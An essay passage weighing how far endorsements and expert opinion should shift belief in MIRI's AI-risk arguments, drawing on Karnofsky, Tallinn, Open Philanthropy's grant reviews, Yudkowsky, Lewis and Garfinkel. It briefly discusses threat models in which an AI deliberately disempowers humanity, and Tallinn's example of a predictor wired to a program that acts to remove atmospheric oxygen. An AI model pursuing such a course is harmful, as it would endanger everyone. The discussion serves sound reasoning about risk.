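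In September 2016 Karnofsky published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and one of the issues was AI risk. When he first came across the idea in 2007, parts of it intrigued him and parts made no sense to him. He had guessed that the relevant experts had strong reasons for not worrying, perhaps including the distinction between tools and agents, and simply weren't bothering to argue with people who did worry. He changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers, saw how they received Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a Future of Life Institute safety conference in Puerto Rico. The experts had not been keeping a decisive objection to themselves. In the terms of the model, he had treated people who had never considered the argument as if they had weighed and rejected it.

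But he did not adopt the institute's argument. By 2016 he was working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder that grew out of GiveWell. That year, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that AI risk would be a major priority and defined his subject as "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could meet that definition without maximising a utility function or making a sudden jump in its abilities. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 the same year, but said it had strong reservations about MIRI's technical research.

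Other people who later became worried about AI also accepted some of the institute's claims and rejected others. Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His earlier silence reflected his view about timing, and he changed his mind because AI systems had progressed, not because he had reconsidered the case for Friendliness theory.

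Christiano's position is unusually well documented. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In his 2022 essay "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", he accepted that AI systems might deliberately and permanently disempower humanity. But he expected more gradual progress in AI than Yudkowsky did, and he thought researchers could learn a good deal about controlling it from experiments before the decisive moment. Muehlhauser had already said in 2012 that the institute's broad case did not depend on a sudden jump, so someone who shares Christiano's view of the pace can still accept that case, though that view is harder to reconcile with near-certainty of disaster.

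Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, supported expanding the field of AI safety and considered work on AI one of the best ways to do good. Yet the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* records his view that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, given the money and careers that people were committing because of them. Estimates of the danger also differed within the field. One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which covers 44 people, notes that he had correctly predicted that people at MIRI would give much higher estimates than the others.

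Karnofsky's inference was therefore a poor guide to whether AI risk deserved attention, since many eminent people came to agree that it did. It was a better guide to the specific argument the institute was making in 2012, because few of the later supporters took up Friendliness theory and the institute itself eventually stopped relying on a technical solution. This does not prove that the theory was mistaken, because the institute gave it up partly for lack of time.

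## Do endorsements still matter to a reader who can follow the arguments?

Karnofsky looked at other people's reactions in 2011 because he knew too little about AI research to rely on his own. A reader who knows more can examine the argument itself. Yudkowsky claimed in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) that someone who does this thoroughly learns almost nothing more from an expert's opinion.

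### The sprinkler and the expert

Yudkowsky's essay begins with a listener, Arthur, and four speakers. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a teenage delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks and give no reasons. Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics and explain why they believe it. David's explanation is good and Ernie's relies on leaps of faith, so Arthur again settles on 90% and 10%.

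Arthur then asks Barry and Charles for their arguments, and David and Ernie for their credentials. Barry and Charles give equally good technical cases, with references that check out, and Arthur now finds Barry's claim only slightly more believable than Charles's. David and Ernie have the same credentials, and Arthur still finds David's claim more believable. Good reasons can therefore make up for missing credentials, but once an author has given everything they relied on, credentials can't make up for a bad argument.

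To explain the difference, Yudkowsky uses a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. When it is running, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Nothing else makes the pavement slippery, so:

P(slippery | sprinkler on) = 90%

P(slippery | night) = 10% × 90% = 9%

P(slippery | night, sprinkler on) = 90%

Night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so someone who already knows that the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement from hearing that it is night. Probability theorists say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

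Yudkowsky thinks that truth, arguments and experts form a similar chain:

truth of a claim → quality of the arguments for it → expert's belief

True claims tend to have better arguments in their favour, and experts who see good arguments tend to accept them. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, even if the reader has never seen them. But if the reader already knows exactly how good the arguments are, the expert's belief adds nothing:

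P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

An endorsement is one step further along the chain, so if the argument screens off the endorser's belief, it screens off her endorsement too.

### Three conditions

The formula holds only if the expert has no information about the claim that the reader lacks. For a real argument, this requires three things.

Yudkowsky himself says that the reader must be able to evaluate every step, and that to anyone else the technical arguments are "just impressive noises". Most readers of a long argument can follow it but may miss a flaw. Suppose that 80% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones would convince a particular reader. If she starts out 20% confident that an argument is sound and it convinces her, she should move to 50%. Her own reading has the same likelihood ratio as an endorsement from a fair judge with no other motive. The stranger's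 endorsement from the two-route model would then take her to 75%, provided that the stranger judged independently and would not have missed the same flaws.

A much better reader would find 99% of sound arguments and 1% of unsound ones convincing. If an argument convinces her, she should be 96% confident that it is sound, and the stranger's endorsement would raise that only to 99%. The endorsement helps to the extent that she may have misjudged the argument.

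Failing to find a flaw in an argument is only moderate evidence that there isn't one, especially for a reader who has often found persuasive arguments to be wrong. People often behave as if they know this. The essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, observes that even very clever people decline to act on some arguments they cannot refute, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. The essay calls this tendency "commendable".

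The second condition is that the published argument contains everything the expert's belief rests on. In a comment under *Argument Screens Off Authority*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that this is common. He replied that outside a few fields, full technical cases and audiences able to understand them are rare, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. An engineer who distrusts a bridge design may cite one calculation when her doubt comes mostly from the dozens of similar bridges she has worked on.

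Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's point but thought that people usually give authority too much credit when they can partly evaluate an argument. He recommended relying on the argument wherever possible. He made an exception for global warming, where there is so much evidence that a layperson will do better by trying to work out whom to trust than by trying to check it all.

In 2024 another commenter argued that the opposite mistake had become more common. In the commenter's view, popular cranks win debates because their audiences wrongly believe they understand the technical points. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and someone who evaluates only part of the argument may miss it. Neither Yudkowsky nor the commenter offered data on which mistake is more common.

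Finally, the reader must know all the counterevidence that experts know. Yudkowsky concedes that this condition never fully holds. A good authority is more likely than the reader to have heard of any counterevidence, and the reader can't remove that advantage by studying only the evidence the authority cites. Rice, in *Epistemic deference*, suggests that knowing the "full story" means knowing the reasoning behind other people's positions as well as one's own. By that standard, someone who has read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but none of its critics doesn't know the full story.

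Yudkowsky also conceded that experience matters, because arguments are hard to reduce to pure mathematics and judging an informal step may take intuitions that come only from decades of work. He accepted that people should trust the physicist E. T. Jaynes slightly more than him on Bayesian probability, even when both say exactly the same thing. But he thought a strong argument could easily outweigh this advantage. He mentioned that he had found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, an error that anyone who can do the algebra can confirm without knowing who found it.

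Arguments about AI risk contain few steps like that. MIRI's claim that a superintelligence would very likely have the wrong goals depends on how training shapes an AI system, how closely today's systems resemble future ones, and whether developers would notice a problem in time. Researchers can test parts of this on existing models, but nobody can safely run the decisive experiment. So readers have to judge how strongly each consideration supports the conclusion, and a specialist may do this better. All three conditions fail to some degree, so a specialist's verdict can still be useful.

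### An example: must a capable AI maximise something?

One premise that seems easy to check is that a sufficiently capable AI will act as if it were maximising a utility function. According to Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Yudkowsky prominently featured an argument for this premise, the coherence argument, in a 2016 introduction to AI risk.

The argument starts with an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to exchange any fruit for one it prefers. A trader could repeat this cycle of exchanges forever and collect a penny each time. A capable agent would presumably avoid such losses, so its preferences should be consistent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions behaves as if it maximises the expected value of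 some utility function. A mathematically trained reader can check the proof, find it valid and conclude that the premise is secure.

But the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the theorem barely constrains the agent's utility function. If a utility function can score whole histories of the world, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives the highest score to a lifetime of twitching. The theorem therefore does not show that a capable AI will pursue large goals in the outside world, and the danger depends on it doing so.

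Garfinkel found this objection strong but did not know how many researchers agreed. Defenders of the coherence argument say that, whatever the theorem alone implies, competition will favour systems that use resources efficiently to pursue a goal. MIRI currently gives another reason, which is that solving problems over a long time horizon is nearly the same as pursuing a goal.

Suppose a reader has checked the proof and found no flaw, but has not heard of Shah's objection. She thinks there is a 70% chance that no serious objection exists. She then learns that someone else, either a specialist or a celebrity, endorses the argument. Suppose either would endorse it 60% of the time if they knew of no serious objection, and 10% of the time if they knew of one. They differ only in how likely they are to have heard of a serious objection if one exists.

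| | Specialist | Celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of knowing a serious objection if one exists | 80% | 2% |
| P(endorses, if no serious objection exists) | 60% | 60% |
| P(endorses, if one exists) | 20% | 59% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.02 |
| Reader moves from 70% to | 88% | Just over 70% |

The specialist's endorsement is useful because she would probably have withheld it if a serious objection existed. The celebrity may be just as honest and have read the argument as carefully as the reader did, but he has seen the same text and is equally unlikely to know what is missing from it. This calculation leaves out the chance that he catches a mistake the reader overlooked, but his fame does not make that more likely.

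If the specialist does not endorse the argument, the reader should lower her confidence in it to about 54%, but she would do better to ask the specialist why. Once the specialist has explained the twitching robot, the reader can judge the objection for herself, and the specialist's authority matters much less.

### The case for modesty

People who know all the same arguments can still disagree. According to the screening-off formula, anyone who has evaluated the arguments correctly can ignore the others' opinions. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues instead that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally good judge, and much less than an expert's.

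Lewis's main example is a disagreement about a tree. Adam is 80% confident that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. They are equally good judges and have told each other everything they know about it. Oliver, who has not seen the tree, has no reason to favour either of them, so he should settle on 60%. Over 10,000 such disagreements, he would make smaller errors on average by splitting the difference than by siding with one of them. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should also move to 60%, because the right answer can't depend on which of them one is.

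Adam might object that he has good reasons based on the shape of the leaves. Lewis replies that Adam's 80% already includes those reasons, so giving them more weight after averaging would count them twice.

Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether a reader can know how good an argument is. Yudkowsky's formula assumes she can. Lewis thinks people usually agree on which considerations matter and which conclusion each supports, but go wrong when weighing them against each other. If he is right, a reader who has followed every step of MIRI's case may still be far off in her overall estimate, and other people's estimates can correct hers. He compares a layperson's opinion to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who has read the clock learns nothing more about the time from the sundial, so here the expert's verdict screens off the reader's own.

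Lewis is especially suspicious of "silver bullet" arguments, simple points that seem to refute a whole profession. A student in an introductory economics class may learn an apparently decisive argument against the minimum wage, then discover that economists remain divided even though they all know the argument. The economists probably know something else that the student doesn't. Lewis suggests that people who believe they have found an argument experts have missed should show it to the experts. If it barely changes the experts' minds, it was probably weaker than it looked.

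His practical rule is to find the relevant experts, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. In the AI Impacts survey, AI researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction or similar disaster varied widely, so a reader who treated those researchers as the relevant experts would doubt both claims that disaster is nearly certain and confident dismissals of the risk.

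But choosing the experts can require knowledge of the subject. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether a bomb could be many orders of magnitude more powerful than any existing explosive. Experts on explosives would have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose between them, the questioner would need to recognise that the question was really about physics. AI risk, which also spans several fields, poses the same problem. Lewis admits that weighing rival groups of experts begins to look like judging the arguments oneself. This weakens his case for modesty on the questions where a reader would most like a rule.

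He also accepts that nobody would make discoveries if everyone deferred, so he suggests keeping two estimates, one "by my lights" and one "all things considered". Adam can say that the tree looks 80% likely to be an oak to him, while betting as if the chance were 60%. Adam should usually report the first figure. Suppose Beatrice privately thinks 40%, moves to 60% after hearing Adam's view, and tells people only the new figure. A third judge, Charlie, also privately thinks 40%. He averages 80%, 60% and 40% and gets 60%, but the average of their private judgements is only 53%, because he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice. A reader can make the same mistake with a list of endorsers if it doesn't show who was swayed by whom.

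### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Yudkowsky takes the other side in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book published within weeks of Lewis's essay. He argues that how far to trust a group of experts depends on what happens when they make a mistake. Anyone who notices an underpriced share can profit by buying it, which corrects the price, so an amateur should not expect to beat the stock market. But an economist who noticed a mistake in Japan's monetary policy could not profit by correcting it, and the officials in charge had little to gain personally from getting it right. Yudkowsky had sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. He believes events proved them right when the bank changed its policy in 2013 and growth improved.

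This gives readers a reason to look at experts' incentives before deferring to them. Readers don't have to be cleverer than every expert to do so. In the Japanese case, Yudkowsky was choosing between groups of economists, which is much easier than finding a mistake they had all missed. He also thinks that much apparent modesty comes from a fear of claiming more status than one deserves, and has little to do with accuracy.

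Lewis considers the idea that incentives can make a whole field go wrong, but answers that bad incentives rarely make experts worse than amateurs. A drug company wants evidence that its product works, but that evidence is easier to produce if the drug does work. He also asks people who dismiss the experts, "How are you better?" Their own biases may be just as strong, and they usually know less.

Employees of AI companies have financial reasons to believe their work is safe, and people who have built careers on warning about AI have reasons to believe it is dangerous. A reader who cites only one of these biases will end up with the conclusion she started with. She can discount both groups' views somewhat, but she still has to evaluate the arguments.

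Lewis also replies that people with a reputation for being right against the experts are like venture capitalists, whose bold guesses succeed more often than chance but still usually fail. He recommends trusting the experts somewhat less when such a person disagrees with them, but not switching sides. However, he relies on his own impression rather than a systematic count of contrarians' successes and failures. *Inadequate Equilibria* has a similar weakness, since its few well-chosen cases can't establish how often amateurs who try its method succeed.

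### Should readers defer to Yudkowsky?

Lewis also complained that the effective altruist and rationalist communities, in which many people worry about AI, praised independent thinking but in practice deferred heavily to a few "thought leaders". *Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) defines deferring as adopting someone else's view on a question over one's own independent view, or instead of forming one. If Lewis is right, some endorsements of MIRI's argument from within those communities may just repeat Yudkowsky's opinion.

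Garfinkel had the same worry when he wrote his 2022 post. Yudkowsky had recently announced his "Death with Dignity" strategy, and Garfinkel thought some people were more frightened than they needed to be because they gave Yudkowsky's opinion too much weight. He agreed that AI risk deserved extremely serious attention, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits, in percent. But he argued that Yudkowsky's estimate should count for no more than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject.

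Garfinkel supported this with examples from Yudkowsky's record:

- In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and expected it to cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a small team having a few deep insights and building a world-changing AI in a basement, with little computing power. Huge amounts of computing power and data have since proved central to AI progress.
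- By the early 2010s he thought disaster about 50% likely, although in Garfinkel's view the arguments still had important gaps. They often assumed a very sudden jump in AI abilities, which many researchers later found less convincing.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked these examples and a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. The examples support the claim that Yudkowsky has sometimes been badly overconfident, but they can't show how often. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction, and he has since disowned his work from before 2003. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not done enough to weigh these failures against Yudkowsky's long experience with the subject.

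Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that the post judged Yudkowsky, a pioneer, by a standard suited to routine forecasting. He argued that anyone who makes big claims about a new subject will get some wrong, and so will have more mistakes to criticise than someone who says little. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had an excellent record of finding important ones. Ngo considered the effective altruism community's strong shift towards Yudkowsky's views better evidence than anything in the post. That shift is weaker evidence if many people changed their views out of deference to him, as Lewis had suggested.

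Garfinkel answered that being an unusually innovative thinker is different from giving reliable probabilities. His readers already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%.

Ngo thought that many decisions do not depend much on such figures. Suppose that a funder is considering a project whose value depends on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims. Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance and everyone else gives them 10%. The funder halves Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, and then gives it 30% of the weight:

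0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

The result is about twice the 10% she would have used without him, and Ngo considered a factor of two small compared with the other uncertainties in funding AI research. Shah replied that the effect can be far larger when a funder chooses between causes. Preventing extinction by an engineered virus would matter in only one future in 10,000 if AI were 99.99% certain to kill everyone, but in more than half of futures if the chance were below 50%.

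Ngo's view of deference suits a reader deciding what to study, and Garfinkel's suits one deciding how far to act on MIRI's estimate. Someone might support the last-resort military action in MIRI's draft treaty if disaster were 90% likely but not if it were 5% likely. Garfinkel acknowledges that Yudkowsky has spent a great deal of time explaining his reasoning so that people can judge it on its merits, and has often warned against too much deference. A reader who works through that reasoning and the best objections to it has less need to rely on Yudkowsky's confidence or on Garfinkel's list of his mistakes.

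## What kind of endorsement would be good evidence for a specific argument?

Karnofsky wanted Thiel and Kurzweil to agree on the record with the institute's arguments, and he wrote in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* that this would have shifted his views "somewhat". A modest shift would have been appropriate, because a sentence from Thiel would have shown which claim he accepted, but not whether he had looked for mistakes in it.

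Karnofsky had described stronger evidence a year earlier. In an email to Tallinn that GiveWell published, he wrote that he would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the substance, or if he saw a broad enough consensus of people "who ought to know better than I". He did not say how to recognise such people.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and cannot settle the question from her own knowledge. He lists five things she could use to choose between them:

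1. the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
2. agreement from further experts
3. appraisals by people able to judge the experts, including degrees and other credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

The novice can rarely check the arguments directly, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. But she can watch how experts debate them. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are much weaker signs of expertise, since a coached witness can have both.

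On interests, he cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions were reached in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence, and that she can use them because she can check some predictions she could not have made herself. In 2000, for example, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and check. A forecaster who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject. Nobody can wait to see whether an argument about human extinction was right, so a reader has to use an endorser's record on related questions.

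A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that novices have little hope of settling such disputes by assessing the issue themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts will reliably give them a better justified judgement. Someone reading an endorsement has an easier task than Goldman's novice, who has to decide which expert is right. The reader only has to estimate whether this person was more likely to endorse the argument if it was sound than if it wasn't.

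### Six conditions

Goldman's list needs some changes before it fits endorsements. His experts are arguing about one known question and the novice hears both of them, whereas an endorser may be vague about what she accepts and readers may never hear from anyone who disagreed. An endorsement is strong evidence for a specific argument if it meets six conditions:

1. **The endorser names the claim.** Goldman could take this for granted.
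2. **She has examined the argument.** The best sign is that she can answer objections to it, as in Goldman's debate.
3. **She is competent to judge it.** Credentials, other experts' appraisals and track records all bear on this.
4. **She reached her verdict independently.** Without this, agreement between experts adds little or nothing.
5. **She gains little from endorsing it.** Gains include money and friendship, but also publicity for a cause she would support anyway.
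6. **She would have published a negative verdict.** Otherwise readers hear from her only if she approves.

The cancer drug figures could reflect a failure of either of the last two conditions. Company money may have influenced what the researchers concluded, or companies may have kept unfavourable results out of print. The companies may also have sponsored better drugs. Someone who sees only the published studies can't tell which happened.

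Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy both come closer to meeting the conditions than Thiel or Kurzweil did.

### Tallinn's search for a rebuttal

The institute's staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good intellectual rebuttal to their ideas. They said he hadn't found one and was now a donor and an explicit supporter.

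Tallinn had given his own reasons a few weeks earlier, when he and another donor offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts. In a statement still on MIRI's website, he said that machines would replace humans as the most intelligent species this century and would then steer history. He argued that humanity had one chance to get the transition right, so the importance of the institute's work "cannot be overestimated". He had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the challenge as seriously, and concluded that the institute was worth following across ten time zones.

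This describes a search for organisations, not for rebuttals. Tallinn did not mention a search for rebuttals in the edited transcript of his phone call with Karnofsky that May either, so the transcript does not corroborate the staff's version. That version is still plausible, because Tallinn told Karnofsky in a later email that he had already heard one of Karnofsky's worries, about the dangers of narrower AI systems, from a critic of the institute.

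The call and the six weeks of emails that followed are better evidence than the story, because readers can see what Tallinn had examined. Karnofsky began by asking whether the institute had produced papers or tools likely to make AI friendly. Tallinn answered, "My knowledge of [the institute's] research output is limited." He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. As a lifelong programmer, he also vouched for the staff's intelligence and their grasp of the problems.

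He clearly endorsed the importance of the cause, the size of the risk and the ability of the staff. He also defended several steps of the argument, including the claim that a self-improving AI could advance too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake. He could say little in support of the research meant to prevent this.

Karnofsky then tried an early version of his tool objection. He described a computer that suddenly becomes far better than people at prediction without rewriting its own code, and that only reports its results. Tallinn thanked him for proposing a scenario "that i hadn't even considered". A day later he replied that someone could easily connect such a machine to a simple program that acts on its results, such as one that repeatedly queries it for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

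By late June, Karnofsky and Tallinn had found where they disagreed. Karnofsky's objection held only if the first AGI was a tool, had no harmful side effects, and was never used to build a more dangerous kind of AGI. Tallinn gave that combination less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%. He thought Karnofsky gave it more than 99%. Karnofsky said that was not exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn accepted that anyone who thought the chance was that high would see very little value in the institute's work.

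Neither man won in Goldman's sense, since each kept answering the other. But Tallinn dealt with a new objection on its merits and said what would follow if he was wrong about it, which few people who only admired the staff could have done.

### What a failed search shows

Suppose that every unsound argument has a good rebuttal somewhere, and that a searcher has a chance q of finding it. If we ignore the possibility that a bad rebuttal takes him in, he never finds one for a sound argument, so coming back with nothing has this ratio:

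likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − q)

The value of the search depends on q, how likely it was to succeed. A reader who starts at 20% should move to 71% if q is 90%, 33% if it is 50%, and only 22% if it is 10%.

Several days is much longer than most donors spend looking for reasons not to give, and many people in the Bay Area work on AI. But Tallinn told Karnofsky that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the issue, and that those who were had often learned of it from the institute's work. People who have never thought about an argument rarely have a rebuttal ready. The search also missed the scenario that Karnofsky put to Tallinn three months after the staff told their story, which became a main objection in the 2012 critique. Later events suggest that the objection may be a poor one, but a thorough search should have found it. I would put q well below 90%.

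An argument can also be hard to rebut because it is vague. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, raised this problem on the phone call. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they most likely would not apply to what actually happened. Tallinn's search could not have protected him against this, because nobody can produce a decisive counterexample to a claim that has no definite meaning.

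His emails also show only what he thought of the institute's case in 2011, after testing it for six weeks against one able critic. At the 2018 Effective Altruism Global conference, he discussed how his views on AI had become more complex.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI's research

Five years later, Open Philanthropy went much further than Tallinn had. Karnofsky was its executive director and one of the three people responsible for the decision. MIRI chose five recent papers and results it considered noteworthy, giving some preference to work by newer staff, as Open Philanthropy had asked. All five came from MIRI's "Agent Foundations" programme, the theoretical work that had grown out of the old interest in Friendliness. Four dealt with how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet had time to prove or disprove. The fifth was about how a computer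 system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

The reviewers included four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Amodei) and eight outsiders, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Two advisers read each of the four written papers. Three of those papers also had two outside reviewers each, and the fourth had one. The fifth result was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a staff member, reviewed it. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the programme was meant to make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

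Overall, they judged the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally did not think that solving the programme's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

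One paper did much better. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had built a system in which a program can reason about programs that check proofs about other programs, and so on to any chosen depth. An AI might need something similar to verify its own replacement. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer called the results an important milestone but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried them on an actual self-updating program.

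The two advisers who read the same paper focused less on its difficulty. One thought it about as promising as other proposed safety research. The other thought it less promising, expecting AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than on proving theorems. The outside reviewer's praise is strong evidence that Fallenstein and Kumar did difficult work well, but almost no evidence that the work would make AI safer, which was the claim that MIRI's case for itself depended on.

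Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 for one, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Anyone who read the amount as approval of the research would have been badly wrong, but Open Philanthropy had published its reasons. It was unsure of its own assessment, wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, and credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values early and in detail. It also thought that MIRI gave an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents, and it made the grant partly because it valued having some people in the field who held that view, though it did not share it.

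None of the reviewers was asked to judge whether AI would be catastrophic by default. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares identified what the reviews had left open. He suspected that he and the advisers disagreed about how hard it is to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and about whether basic research can change which kind of AI comes first. Both questions are central to MIRI's case, and an expert on proofs or learning algorithms has no special authority on either.

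### One enthusiastic reviewer

The confidential result became *Logical Induction*, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. For example, someone who has seen many digits of pi should think a distant digit is as likely to be a 3 as a 5, even though the answer is already fixed. Open Philanthropy (2017) reported a very positive review of this work by an unnamed machine learning researcher. The researcher was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding both by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers and by the field at large. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who met these three criteria to a similar extent and was as excited about MIRI's research.

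It gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, and said the review was a large part of the reason. The other reason was that it had made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement.

The review still supported only a cautious claim. Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments left the funder sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable, but the funder now had a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. A small probability can justify a large grant, as with the donor who needs only a 0.025% chance of success.

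One enthusiastic review can offset a dozen lukewarm ones if reviewers are unlikely to be enthusiastic even about good research. MIRI had predicted that the 2016 reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If a reviewer had a 10% chance of being enthusiastic when the research was good and a 5% chance when it wasn't, a lukewarm review would have a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, and an enthusiastic one a ratio of 2. Twelve independent lukewarm reviews would have a combined ratio of about 0.52, which one enthusiastic review would almost exactly cancel.

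The calculation is only as reliable as MIRI's prediction, which also gave MIRI an excuse for bad reviews. But MIRI made the prediction before it knew the results. The funder published the prediction and admitted that few people were clearly qualified to assess the work.

### Six endorsers compared

The table gives scores for these two cases and four from earlier sections. In Open Philanthropy's case, the claim being judged is that MIRI's research would reduce the risk. In the other cases, it is the main argument of the organisation or text that was supported. The scores describe how each verdict was reached, not whether it was favourable.

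| | Names the claim | Examined it | Competent | Independent | Gains little | Would publish a negative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, 2011 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Unknown |
| Open Philanthropy, 2016–17 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Thiel, 2011 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Unknown |
| Kurzweil, 2007–10 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
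| Typical pause-letter signatory | No | Partly | Partly | Unknown | No | No |
| Wolfsthal, 2025 | Yes | Probably | Partly | Probably | Probably | No |

- Tallinn learned of the problem from the institute but tested its argument against objections, and if he had found a good rebuttal he might simply have kept his money.
- Open Philanthropy published its doubts along with its grant, although Christiano had worked with MIRI and the funder regarded MIRI as part of the same effective altruism community.
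- Thiel praised the institute's goal, staff and efficiency without saying what he thought of its reasoning.
- Kurzweil knew Yudkowsky's approach and published a different one, so his board seat could not mean that he accepted it.
- The signatory put a name to a text full of claims and often signed to draw attention to AI, while people who declined mostly stayed silent.
- Wolfsthal called the case for near-certain annihilation compelling, but his expertise is in nuclear weapons, and the publisher would not have printed a bad review from him.

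Open Philanthropy scores best, and its verdict on MIRI's research was mostly negative. Its willingness to publish such verdicts is a reason to believe its praise of MIRI's early work on the alignment problem. Its doubts also don't look like hostility to the subject, since Karnofsky later narrowed his own work to making the transition to advanced AI go well, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview with him.

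### Must an endorser meet all six?

The six conditions differ a great deal in importance, and an endorser who partly fails some of them can still provide useful evidence. Nobody in the table meets all six, and a critic could fairly say that no real person ever will. Requiring all of them would then seem to be a way of dismissing every endorsement while appearing open to persuasion.

The stranger in the two-route model is a fair judge with only a 5% chance of endorsing an argument for other reasons. The next table shows what happens if she badly fails one condition but meets the rest.

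| Condition she fails | What is assumed | Likelihood ratio | Reader at 20% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.97 | 43% |
| Names the claim | She had a 60% chance of giving the same general praise without accepting the argument | 1.19 | 23% |
| Examined it | The argument itself never had a chance to convince her | 1 | 20% |
| Competent | A quarter of arguments convince her, sound or not | 1 | 20% |
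| Independent | She repeats the verdict of someone the reader has already counted | 1 | No further change |
| Gains little | She had a 50% chance of endorsing it for other reasons | 1.27 | 24% |
| Would publish a negative verdict | The organisation asked 20 people like her, and readers learn only that at least one agreed | 1.05 | 21% |

It matters most that the endorser has examined the argument and is competent to judge it, and nearly as much that she names the claim she is endorsing and has little to gain from doing so. The importance of her independence and her willingness to publish a negative verdict depends on other people. If a reader picks one person in advance and looks up her opinion, a favourable verdict is equally good evidence whether or not she would have published an unfavourable one. Her willingness to do so matters a great deal if the reader sees only the names that an organisation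 chose to print.

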